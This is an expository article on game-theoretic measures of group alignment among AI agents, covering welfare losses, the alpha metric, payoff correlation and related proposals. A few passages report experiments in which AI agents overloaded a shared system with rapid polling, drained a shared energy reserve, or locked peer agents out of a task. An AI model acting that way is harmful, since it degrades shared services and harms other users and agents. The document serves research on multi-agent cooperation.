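# Measuring Group Alignment in Multi-Agent Systems and Its Relation to Individual Alignment

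## Games, welfare and the two senses of group alignment

Group alignment is the degree to which several agents, acting at the same time, come close to the best result they could achieve as a group. Its study draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide, and on cooperative AI, a newer field that studies how artificial agents deal with one another and with the people they work for. The basic problem is that several agents can each do what their own user would want and still bring about a result that all the users regret.

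Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give a simple case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share one online service that can handle requests only at a limited rate. Each assistant can send requests as fast as would benefit its user's task, or hold back. If too many go fast, the service slows down for everyone, even though every assistant is loyal to its user. The assistants do not know one another and have no channel for agreeing on a limit, and they decide too quickly and too often for their users to approve each step.

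Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, observed something close to this in an experiment. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents managing job queues for a system with finite bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same pattern in a shared energy reserve. A withdrawal meets one agent's present demand, but similar withdrawals by several agents deplete the reserve and leave the whole group with less later.

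### Games and equilibrium

Game theory reduces such situations to a table of numbers. A strategic-form game has a list of players, each with a set of strategies and a utility function. A strategy profile, or outcome, consists of one strategy for each player, and each utility function assigns a number to every profile. The players choose without seeing one another's choices.

The shared service becomes the prisoner's dilemma when there are only two players. Each player either cooperates (holds back) or defects (goes fast). They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

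A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as much utility as any other, given what the other players are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response both to cooperation (a utility of 3 rather than 2) and to defection (1 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Both would have to switch to cooperation at once, and the definition covers only changes by a single player.

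Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their ordinary ("pure") strategies. The utility of a mixed profile is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

### Four test games

The prisoner's dilemma and three other two-player games are enough to show most of what a measure of group alignment has to cope with.

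In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. The loser would always rather have shown the other side, so no pure profile is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability one half, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

In the mammoth hunt, two bands of hunter-gatherers share all their food, so each outcome is worth the same to both. If both hunt, each band gets 10; if both gather, each gets 2; if one hunts while the other gathers, the hunt fails and each gets 1. Suppose one band expects the other to hunt with probability q. Hunting is worth 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q, and gathering is worth q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. The two are equal at q = 1/10. The game therefore has three equilibria: both hunt, both gather, or each hunts with probability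 1/10. The third is worth only 1.9 to each band.

Route choice comes from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024). Two self-driving cars choose between the Autobahn (A), worth 6, and a beachfront road (B), worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. Road A is the best response to either choice (3 against 2, and 6 against 0), so the only equilibrium puts both cars on the Autobahn with 3 each. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no single outcome is better for both cars than the equilibrium, because at least one car would have to take the beachfront road, where it gets at most 2. They could still agree to toss a coin for the Autobahn, which would give each an average payoff of 4.

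| Game (first / second strategy) | Both first | Player 1 first, player 2 second | Player 1 second, player 2 first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Mammoth hunt (hunt / gather) | 10, 10 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Route choice (A / B) | 3, 3 | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

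### What the numbers mean

A utility function represents a player's preferences: the player prefers one outcome, or one gamble over outcomes, to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Sourbut and colleagues cite the standard textbook result that two utility functions u and u′ represent the same preferences exactly when u′ = a·u + b for some positive number a and some number b (a "positive affine transformation"). Such a transformation preserves preferences because a gamble with expected utility E under u has expected utility aE + b under u′, so the gamble with the larger E still ranks higher. Degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

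Other transformations can keep the order of the outcomes but change the preferences, because the sizes of the gaps between outcomes affect which risks a player will take. Squaring the payoffs of the mammoth hunt gives 100, 4 and 1, in the same order as before. But a band that expects its partner to hunt with probability 5% would gather under the original payoffs (expected payoff 1.95, against 1.45 for hunting) and hunt under the squared ones (5.95, against 3.85 for gathering).

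Rescaling one player's utilities leaves best responses and equilibria unchanged, because these depend only on each player's own preferences, but it can change which outcome has the largest total utility. If the first player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by 10, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium, but the largest total shifts from mutual cooperation (now 20 + 2 = 22) to the outcome in which the first player defects and the second cooperates (30 + 0 = 30). Adding utilities therefore requires a decision about how much one player's unit counts against another's, and the players' preferences do not determine that.

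### Three levels of welfare

Welfare is the sum of the players' utilities at an outcome. Other ways of combining utilities exist, for instance ones that give more weight to the worst-off player, but the sum is the usual starting point. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a write-up of research that the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner mentored, adopts it for simplicity, after citing a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi as a reason to combine utilities linearly. Three quantities follow from it:

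- Attained welfare is what the group actually gets: Σᵢ uᵢ(s), where s is the profile the players choose.
- Attainable welfare is the most that any joint choice could give the group: the maximum over all profiles s of Σᵢ uᵢ(s).
- Ideal welfare is the total if every player got its own favourite outcome at the same time: Σᵢ max uᵢ(s), with a separate maximum for each player.

Attainable welfare is the largest sum of the players' utilities in any single profile. Ideal welfare is the sum of each player's largest utility, even if those utilities come from different profiles. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting alone, which gives a utility of 3, so ideal welfare is 6. However, the most the two players can reach together is 4. Attained welfare can never exceed attainable welfare, and attainable welfare can never exceed ideal welfare.

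Mixed strategies do not raise attainable welfare, because the welfare of a mixed profile is an average over pure outcomes, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare as the average utility per player rather than the sum, so their attainable and ideal welfare for route choice are 4 and 6 instead of 8 and 12. When the number of players is fixed, the same outcome is best under either measure.

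| Game | Attained in equilibrium | Attainable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mammoth hunt | 20, 4 or 3.8 | 20 | 20 |
| Route choice | 6 | 8 | 12 |

### Aligned interests and aligned conduct

Calling a group aligned can mean that its members want compatible things or that they act in ways that make the group do well. The first sense depends only on the players' interests, so the payoff table is enough to measure it. Measuring the second also requires the strategies the players chose. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* formalizes this distinction by defining "global" metrics as functions of the game alone and "local" metrics as functions of the game and a strategy profile. Attainable and ideal welfare are global, and attained welfare is local.

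Players' interests can range from identical to completely opposed. In a common-payoff game, such as the mammoth hunt, all players receive the same utility at every outcome, so they agree about everything. In a constant-sum game, such as matching pennies, the payoffs add up to the same total at every outcome, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Conduct need not follow interests in either case. Two bands that both gather in the mammoth hunt have identical interests but attain a welfare of 4 out of a possible 20. The players of matching pennies are complete opponents but always attain the maximum welfare, because the payoffs sum to 0 at every outcome.

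Swarms of AI agents can end up like the two bands. Anthropic told groups of agents to build a single computer game together. In groups of 80, agents running on its models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), respectively. They closed few of them, so much of their work never became part of the game.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model each had to move the same server program into a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. The three tasks were incompatible whichever model took them on, but the outcomes varied widely. Each model was run for 120 episodes. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not settle. If the instructions fix the agents' interests, the models had the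 same interests and differed only in conduct. But if Mythos 5 also gives some weight to its peers' success, its payoffs are different, and the models differed partly in their interests. Unlike the payoffs in a textbook game, those of real agents have to be inferred, often from the same behaviour they are supposed to explain.

A prediction of how players will act can connect the two properties. If a rule picks one profile for each game, the welfare attained at that profile depends only on the game. Equilibrium is the obvious candidate for such a rule, and it picks a single profile in the prisoner's dilemma and route choice. But the mammoth hunt has three equilibria, with welfare ranging from 3.8 to 20, and the payoffs do not determine which one two real bands would reach.

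### Individual alignment

Neither property reflects whom the players work for. In economics, and now in AI research, the agent is the party that acts and the principal is the party it acts for. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, apply these terms to language-model agents. The principal briefs the agent and receives the results, and the agent talks in a separate channel to a counterparty, such as a vendor, whose interests may diverge from the principal's. Anthropic's *Project Deal* put this arrangement into practice. Claude interviewed participants about what they wanted to trade, at what price and in what negotiating style. Each participant then got a custom agent that posted listings, haggled with the other agents and closed deals, and the participants met afterwards to swap the goods. How hard such an agent should press is an open question even for its makers. Loupia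 (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

Individual alignment is the agreement between an agent's preferences and those of its own principal. Judging it requires two utility functions for the same player, the agent's and the principal's, but the payoff tables above contain only one per player. Sourbut and colleagues call a game with both sets of payoffs a delegation game. They illustrate an alignment failure with a car that takes the Autobahn although its passenger would have preferred the scenic road. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the car's preferences match the passenger's but it miscalculates.

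If every agent in the four games has exactly its principal's utilities, individual alignment is perfect, yet the principals still get only 2 out of an attainable 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 out of 8 in route choice. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, states the general point as "Alignment does not compose." The language-model experiments Großmann cites support this less strongly than the games do. They define alignment in different ways (one counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion, another scores solutions against a set of ethical principles), and, as Großmann concedes, none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The prisoner's dilemma example assumes perfect alignment, and one such game is enough to refute the idea that aligned agents always make an aligned group. How often real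 agents face such games is an empirical question.

Agents that are individually misaligned can also produce a good outcome for the group. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma takes the sum of both principals' payoffs as its utility, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to it, a lone defection by either side 3, and mutual defection 2. Each agent then disagrees with its principal, who would most prefer to defect against a cooperator. But cooperation is now each agent's best response whatever the other does, so both cooperate and the principals receive a combined payoff of 4.

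## Dividing the welfare shortfall into coordination loss and alignment loss

The gap between ideal and attained welfare has two parts. The players could close some of it with a better joint choice. The rest is out of reach, because no single outcome gives every player its favourite result. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, posted in June 2021, separates the two with a pair of bounds, the Coordination-Alignment inequalities. If s is the profile the players choose and t stands for any profile, then

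Σᵢ uᵢ(s) ≤ maxₜ Σᵢ uᵢ(t) ≤ Σᵢ maxₜ uᵢ(t).

From left to right, these are attained, attainable and ideal welfare. The Coordination Inequality, between attained and attainable welfare, holds because s is one of the profiles over which the maximum is taken. The Alignment Inequality, between attainable and ideal welfare, holds because each player gets at most its own maximum at the profile with the greatest welfare, and we can sum this bound over the players.

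Each step has a loss attached to it:

- Coordination loss is attainable welfare minus attained welfare (also called welfare regret).
- Alignment loss is ideal welfare minus attainable welfare.

The metric alpha is the negative of alignment loss, or attainable welfare minus ideal welfare. Its highest and best possible value is 0. Alpha depends only on the payoff table, whereas coordination loss also depends on what the players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, coordination loss is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many players defect, but alpha is always −2.

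### What the metric was meant to do

The researchers arrived at alpha while studying power. They had proved that in a constant-sum game, the players' power, as formally measured, adds up to the same total in every Nash equilibrium. They also had a partial result that power is not scarce in this way in common-payoff games. They expected the games in between to follow a general rule, and to state it they needed a number for how aligned the players of any given game are.

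*Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* sets two criteria for an alignment metric. The metric should be greatest for common-payoff games and smallest for constant-sum games, and it should be consistent with affine transformations of the utilities, since these preserve the structure of the game. The paper gives two ways to make the second criterion stricter. One is to require that the metric itself be an affine function of the players' utilities. The other is to require consistency even when each player's utilities undergo a different transformation, because that still preserves every player's preferences.

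Before alpha, the researchers tried the covariance of the players' payoffs and the plain sum of utilities at a given profile. The sum is constant in a constant-sum game and varies in a common-payoff game, so it only partly meets the first criterion. It also doesn't distinguish a group that chose badly from one that had no better option.

### When each loss is zero

Coordination loss is zero exactly when the players choose a profile that maximises welfare. Constant-sum games, where welfare is the same at every profile, are the only games in which coordination loss is always zero.

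Alignment loss is zero exactly when one profile gives every player its maximum payoff. Equivalently, all Pareto-efficient outcomes have the same payoffs, where an outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. If one profile gives everyone the maximum, any outcome with different payoffs is worse for somebody and better for nobody, so it is not Pareto-efficient. If no profile does, each player still gets its maximum in some Pareto-efficient outcome, but these outcomes cannot all have the same payoffs.

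Common-payoff games satisfy this condition, but so do many others, because it concerns only the top of each player's ranking. Suppose the two bands in the mammoth hunt stop sharing their food. If both hunt, each still gets 10, and if both gather, each still gets 2. But if only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 3, so the bands have opposite preferences about which of them should be the lone hunter. Alignment loss is still zero, because both bands like the joint hunt best. Sourbut and colleagues require their own measure, collective alignment, to reach its maximum only when all preferences are identical, so the bands without shared food would score below the maximum.

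The disagreement that alpha leaves out can matter in practice. If each band expects the other to gather, both gather, and the group loses 16 of an attainable 20. A band that tried to break this pattern by hunting alone would go hungry, while the other band would do better than before.

### The losses in the four games

The table shows both losses at each game's equilibrium. The mammoth hunt has three equilibria, and the table uses the one in which both bands gather.

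| Game | Coordination loss | Alignment loss | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | −2 |
| Matching pennies | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | −2 |
| Mammoth hunt (both gather) | 20 − 4 = 16 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 0 |
| Route choice | 8 − 6 = 2 | 12 − 8 = 4 | −4 |

The names of the two losses fit the mammoth hunt, where the bands' interests are identical, and matching pennies, where the players' interests are completely opposed. They fit the prisoner's dilemma less well. The players lose 2 by defecting, which counts as coordination loss because both could have cooperated. But they defect because their interests conflict, and the loss would disappear if both cared about the sum of the payoffs. Conflicting interests can therefore cause coordination loss too, and alignment loss covers only the part of the shortfall that no joint choice could recover.

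The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies both have an alpha of −2, although only the prisoner's dilemma offers the players a chance of mutual gain. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* attributes this to an arbitrary choice of payoff sizes. If the stakes in matching pennies were 10 instead of 1, its alpha would be −20, so an alpha score means little without knowing the stakes.

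The researchers defend alpha's treatment of constant-sum games by pointing out that alpha cannot be lower than attained welfare minus ideal welfare, because attainable welfare is at least as large as attained welfare. Matching pennies reaches this lower bound, since all of its shortfall is alignment loss. But the prisoner's dilemma also reaches it when both players cooperate, because coordination loss is then zero. Constant-sum games differ in that they stay at the lower bound whatever the players do.

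For two players, attainable welfare also has a lower bound that does not depend on how they play. At player 1's favourite outcome, player 1 gets its maximum and player 2 gets at least its minimum, so attainable welfare is at least the sum of the two. Alignment loss is therefore at most the difference between player 2's best and worst payoffs. The same holds with the players exchanged, so alignment loss cannot exceed the smaller of the two differences. In matching pennies both differences are 2, and alignment loss equals this maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 3, and alignment loss is two thirds of the maximum. Route choice also has a ratio of two thirds (4 out of 6), although its alpha is twice as low. Relating alpha to the stakes in this way separates the prisoner's dilemma from matching pennies, as the first criterion requires.

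### Changing one player's units

Multiplying player 2's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10 moves the welfare optimum, as the same change to player 1's payoffs did earlier. Welfare is now 30 when player 2 exploits player 1 and 22 when both cooperate. Two players who cooperate therefore have a coordination loss of 8, whereas the same behavior had no coordination loss before.

At the equilibrium, attained welfare is now 1 + 10 = 11 and ideal welfare is 3 + 30 = 33. Coordination loss has risen from 2 to 19 and alignment loss from 2 to 3, so coordination loss now makes up 86% of the total shortfall, up from half. With an even larger multiplier, coordination loss would keep growing, but alignment loss would stay at 3. Player 2's payoffs would make up almost all of the group's welfare, and the total would be nearly ideal whenever player 2 got its preferred outcome.

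The same change has a larger effect on matching pennies. If player 2 wins or loses 10 while player 1 wins or loses 1, total welfare is 9 when player 2 wins and −9 when player 1 wins. The game is no longer constant-sum, although the players' preferences are as opposed as ever. In equilibrium each player still wins half the time, so expected welfare is 0 and coordination loss is 9. This loss is counted as a failure to coordinate on a win for player 2, even though alpha is still −2.

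*Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* describes alpha as consistent with affine transformations, but this holds only if all players' utilities are multiplied by the same positive number. Alpha is then multiplied by that number too. Adding a constant to a player's utilities leaves alpha unchanged, even if the constants differ between players, because attainable and ideal welfare change by the same amount.

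Whether this is a fault depends on what a measure of group welfare should do. Sourbut and colleagues apply the strict test only to measures of individual players. They require a collective measure to stay the same under transformations that preserve the group's ordering of outcomes by welfare. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 10 can change that ordering, so they allow a collective measure to change too. This requirement seems more reasonable, since any measure built on a sum depends on how much each term counts. But alpha has no meaning until someone has decided how to weigh the players against each other.

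Rescaling every player's payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 is also a way of weighing the players, so it doesn't avoid the decision. Alpha would then be the same whatever units the players started with, but the difference between one player's best and worst outcomes would count as much as another's, even if one could lose a house and the other a parking space.

### Outcomes that nobody expects

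Alpha also depends heavily on extreme outcomes. Suppose player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma gets a third option, under which player 1 receives 1,000 and player 2 loses 1,000, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never choose this, because defecting is always better for it. The equilibrium is still mutual defection, attainable welfare is still 4, and coordination loss is still 2. But player 1's favourite outcome is now worth 1,000 to it, so ideal welfare rises from 6 to 1,003 and alpha falls from −2 to −999.

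Adding a jackpot for both players has the opposite effect. Suppose each player can also enter any one of a million codes, and both receive 1,000 if they both enter one particular code that neither knows. Attainable and ideal welfare are then both 2,000, so alpha rises to 0 and the players of a prisoner's dilemma count as perfectly aligned. Their coordination loss under mutual defection is 1,998.

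The researchers raise this objection themselves, giving winning the lottery as an example of an implausible but hugely beneficial scenario. The problem arises when an outcome is unlikely because of what the players would have to do, since alpha takes a maximum over all profiles without discounting those the players are unlikely to choose. An ordinary lottery would not cause it, because the payoff table records expected utility, so a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million adds only 1 to a player's payoff.

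The researchers regard this as a weakness of every metric that depends on the game alone, since such a metric has no strategy profile for judging which actions are plausible. Deleting the implausible options first is difficult. An obvious rule would delete any strategy that is worse for its player than some other strategy, whatever the opponent does. This would remove player 2's option to give away a fortune, but it would also remove cooperation from the prisoner's dilemma, leaving mutual defection as the only outcome and an alpha of 0.

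### Normalised regret

Coordination loss has the same problem with stakes as alpha, because a loss of 2 could be trivial in one game and total in another. Normalised regret is coordination loss divided by a range of welfare, and there are two natural choices for that range. The welfare range is the best total payoff that any joint choice could produce minus the worst. The ideal range, which Sourbut and colleagues use in their results, is the sum of all players' best payoffs minus the sum of all players' worst payoffs.

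Researchers who study approximate solutions to optimisation problems arrived at almost the same measure. *Differential approximation* (Ausiello and Paschos, 2005) surveys work on the "differential ratio", which expresses where a solution's value lies between the worst possible value and the best. It equals one minus the ratio of regret to the welfare range. The paper cites a proof that no ratio calculated only from a solution's value and the optimal value can be stable under affine transformations, so the worst value is also needed. If all solutions have the same value, the ratio is 0/0 and is set to 1 by convention. In matching pennies, this convention gives a normalised regret of 0.

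| Game (at equilibrium) | Regret ÷ welfare range | Regret ÷ ideal range |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2/2 = 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, player 2 × 10 | 19/27 = 0.70 | 19/33 = 0.58 |
| Matching pennies | 0 (by convention) | 0/4 = 0 |
| Matching pennies, player 2 × 10 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 9/22 = 0.41 |
| Mammoth hunt (both gather) | 16/18 = 0.89 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| Route choice | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

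In the prisoner's dilemma, the two versions of regret differ by a factor of three. Mutual defection has the lowest total welfare of the four outcomes, so its regret equals the full welfare range. The same regret is only a third of the ideal range, which is wider because it runs from 0 to 6 and no outcome has a total of 0 or 6.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that regret can come close to 1 even when normalised by the ideal range. This can happen with two players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, even if every agent shares its principal's preferences and responds perfectly to the others. A prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs shows this. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0.01, and a lone defector gets 1.01 while the cooperator gets 0. Defection is still always better for the individual. Attainable welfare is 2, attained welfare is 0.02, and the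 ideal range is 2.02, so normalised regret is 0.98. Alignment loss is only 0.02, so a group can have a nearly perfect alpha and still lose almost all of its attainable welfare.

Multiplying all players' utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to each player's utilities, leaves both versions of normalised regret unchanged, even if the constants differ between players. The multiplier cancels between numerator and denominator, and the constants drop out of every difference. The price of anarchy is a ratio of welfare levels, and *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) notes that a common multiplier leaves it unchanged but an added constant does not. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a road network in which all drivers cross the same access road before choosing between two routes. Lengthening the access road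 doesn't affect their choice, but it raises all the costs equally and can bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1, which makes the traffic seem more efficient.

Separate multipliers still change normalised regret, as the rows with player 2's payoffs multiplied by 10 show. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two versions move in opposite directions, one falling from 1 to 0.70 and the other rising from 0.33 to 0.58. The mammoth hunt is an exception because its players have proportional payoffs, so a new multiplier for one of them only changes the scale of the total. Shilov and colleagues use classical results from social choice theory to show that, under mild conditions, a ranking of outcomes that is unaffected by separate multipliers has to use a product of the players' gains over some reference point instead of a sum. Multiplying one player's gains by 10 then multiplies the product by 10 at every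 outcome, so the order stays the same.

Dividing by a range doesn't solve the problem of unlikely outcomes either. When player 2 has the option to give away a fortune, the ideal range of the prisoner's dilemma grows from 6 to 2,003, and normalised regret at mutual defection falls from 0.33 to 0.001. A terrible outcome that everyone would avoid has a similar effect, because it stretches the range downwards. The worst outcome can also be hard to find. Ausiello and Paschos point out that for many problems it is as hard to compute as the best one. For example, if the problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the worst solution is the longest round trip.

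### Questions the researchers left open

The researchers think the two inequalities are probably significant for their work on power. They treat alpha as an illustration of the inequalities and do not claim that it is the "one true alignment metric". The questions they leave open include what the exact metric should be, how it relates to the scarcity of power, and where cooperative ideas of welfare end and competitive bargaining begins. For bargaining, they point to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement and is unaffected by rescaling each player's utility separately. They suspect a link between this solution and their inequalities but do not work one out.

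They also ask how individual incentives are connected to social welfare. Alpha cannot show this because it does not depend on which player controls what. Suppose we swap the two unequal outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, so that a lone cooperator gets 3 and a lone defector gets 0. The table still contains the same four pairs of payoffs, and alpha is still −2. But each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and coordination loss is zero.

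## Measuring how far two parties' preferences agree

Alpha depends only on the players' favourite outcomes and the best joint one, so it misses most of what they agree or disagree about. In 2021 Turner, who was supervising the research on alpha, asked other researchers for a number that would place any two-player game on a scale from constant-sum to common-payoff. He also asked what information the calculation would need besides the payoff table, and allowed that the question might be ill-posed.

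### Correlation between payoffs

An obvious measure of agreement is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's mean payoff over the four outcomes is 1.5. Mutual cooperation puts both players 0.5 above their means, mutual defection puts both 0.5 below, and a lone defection puts the defector 1.5 above and the cooperator 1.5 below. The covariance, which is the average product of these deviations, is (0.25 + 0.25 − 2.25 − 2.25)/4 = −1. It depends on the units, since multiplying one player's payoffs by 10 changes it to −10. The Pearson correlation, written ρ, removes the units by dividing the covariance by the product of the players' standard deviations. Both players have a variance of 1.25, so ρ = −1/1.25 = −0.8.

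If the payoffs vary, the correlation ρ is +1 in every common-payoff game and −1 in every two-player constant-sum game. It also reflects disagreement that alpha does not. When the two bands in the mammoth hunt stop sharing their food, alpha stays at 0, but ρ falls from 1 to 0.84. Multiplying each player's payoffs by a different positive number doesn't change ρ, so there is no need to decide how one player's units compare with the other's.

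Turner had already considered correlation and was not satisfied with it. Correlation is symmetric, so each player must be equally aligned with the other. But if one player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and the other always defects, it seems natural to call the cooperator aligned with the defector and not the reverse. Correlation also doesn't depend on how rationally the players act, whereas Turner thought that alignment depended partly on what actually happens. This second objection applies only if the measure is supposed to describe conduct, because a measure of interests should stay the same when a player blunders.

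His remaining objection is harder to answer. Correlation gives every cell of the payoff table the same weight, including outcomes that no sensible player would choose. Turner's own example hardly shows the problem, since its correlation is still 0.93, but a small change to the prisoner's dilemma does. Suppose player 2 gets a third option that gives both players −1,000, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never use it, but the two outcomes it adds dominate the calculation, and ρ jumps from −0.8 to more than 0.9999. Alpha would not change, because it uses only maxima.

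### One player's effect on the other

The AI-alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of conduct instead. It holds player 1's strategy fixed and compares what player 2 did for player 1 with the best and the worst that player 2 could have done. If the players choose s₁ and s₂, and t stands for any strategy of player 2, the alignment of player 2 with player 1 is

[u₁(s₁, s₂) − minₜ u₁(s₁, t)] / [maxₜ u₁(s₁, t) − minₜ u₁(s₁, t)].

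The result lies between 0 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation always gives the other player the higher of its two possible payoffs, so cooperating scores 1 and defecting scores 0. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator's alignment with the defector is 1, and the defector's alignment with the cooperator is 0. Turner wanted this asymmetry, which correlation lacks, and he provisionally accepted the proposal as a solution to his problem.

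The formula does not include player 2's own utilities, which matter only if we assume something about how player 2 chooses, such as that it plays a best response. Without such an assumption, player 2 can score 1 even in matching pennies by letting player 1 win. Some participants in the discussion questioned this, arguing that if a player reliably does the opposite of what would increase its payoffs, it is unclear in what sense those payoffs are its own.

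Assuming an equilibrium can also leave the measure undefined. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, player 1 expects 0 whatever player 2 does, so the best and worst cases are the same and the formula gives 0/0. Kosoy suggested a version of the game in which player 2 moves after seeing player 1's strategy. If player 1 commits to heads or tails, player 2 can always exploit that choice, and so gets an alignment score of 0.

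Another participant objected that the formula rates an action, whereas Turner had asked about the incentives in a game. People who call an AI system aligned expect it to behave well across many situations. The formula could capture this only if a single "strategy" stood for everything the system ever does, and a high score would then mean little more than high expected utility for us. To measure incentives, the same participant suggested scoring player 2's best response to each strategy of player 1. The best response scores 1 in common-payoff games and 0 in constant-sum games, as Turner wanted. But it also scores 0 throughout the prisoner's dilemma, so the method doesn't place that game between the extremes. In route choice, the second car's best response is the Autobahn, which scores 1 if the first car takes the Autobahn with a probability below 40% and 0 if the probability is higher.

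The mammoth hunt shows a different weakness of the score. When both bands gather, a band that switched to hunting would lower its partner's payoff, so both bands score perfectly even though the group does far worse than it could. The score holds the partner's strategy fixed, so it misses the loss that the bands could avoid by switching together.

### Welfare as a share of the ideal

A contributor named Moss understood alignment as a matter of welfare and proposed one number for the pair:

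(attained welfare − worst total) / (ideal welfare − worst total),

where the worst total is the smallest sum of payoffs in any outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst total is 2 and ideal welfare is 6, so mutual cooperation has a score of 1/2, a lone defection 1/4 and mutual defection 0. Subtracting the score from 1 gives coordination loss plus alignment loss, divided by the distance from the worst total to the ideal. The measure thus puts the two losses of the previous section back together.

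| Game (at equilibrium) | Correlation | Kosoy's measure | Moss's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching pennies | −1 | undefined | 0 |
| Mammoth hunt (both gather) | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Route choice | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |

Turner agreed that mutual defection deserved a 0 but disliked using a single number for both players, under which a lone cooperator and the defector who exploits it both score 1/4. Moss replied that alignment should mean that the players serve their own and each other's interests at the same time, which the prisoner's dilemma never fully allows. That is also why the formula uses ideal welfare. If it used attainable welfare instead, mutual cooperation would score 1, but so would every outcome of matching pennies, if we count 0/0 as 1 as Moss does.

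Moss's measure does not show why a group falls short. Two bands that agree about everything but gather out of mutual distrust score 0.11, close to the 0 of two complete opponents. The measure also has the same problem with units as alpha.

A simpler proposal avoids sums. It marks each player's best outcome for every action the opponent could take. The measure is the number of outcomes marked for both players, divided by the number marked for at least one. It gives 1 for the mammoth hunt, 0 for matching pennies, and 1/3 for both the prisoner's dilemma and route choice. These intermediate values can mislead, because the outcomes marked for both players are by definition the Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, which both players like less than mutual cooperation.

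### An older measure of conflict

Political scientists had worked on the same problem decades earlier. Robert Axelrod's book *Conflict of Interest* (1970) measures how far two parties' demands are incompatible, and *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) gives and criticises the formula. The measure uses a rectangle on a graph with one player's payoff on each axis. The rectangle's lower-left corner is what the players get if they fail to agree, and its upper-right corner would give both players their best payoff. Axelrod's measure is the share of the rectangle that lies beyond any outcome the players can reach together.

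In one of Hausken's examples, the players can agree on payoffs of (4, 3) or (3, 4), and they get (1, 2) if they fail to agree. The rectangle runs from (1, 2) to (4, 4) and has an area of 6. The only part out of reach is the corner where both players demand more than 3, which has an area of 1, so the conflict is 1/6. We can treat the prisoner's dilemma the same way, with mutual defection as the failure to agree. The rectangle then runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and mutual cooperation covers a quarter of it, so the conflict is 3/4. In the mammoth hunt, the conflict is 0. Changing the units of one player's payoffs scales the whole rectangle and the unreachable part by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

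Hausken objects that the upper corner is imaginary, since the players cannot both have their best payoff. The same objection applies to ideal welfare. He also objects that the measured conflict falls as failing to agree gets worse for the players. If failure gave them −9 and −8 instead of 1 and 2, the rectangle would have an area of 156 and the conflict would fall to 1/156, although failure would be much worse for both players. In Hausken's view, a player who loses nothing by holding out creates little open conflict, because the other player expects the holdout and gives in at once. He therefore thinks conflict should rise with what both players stand to lose.

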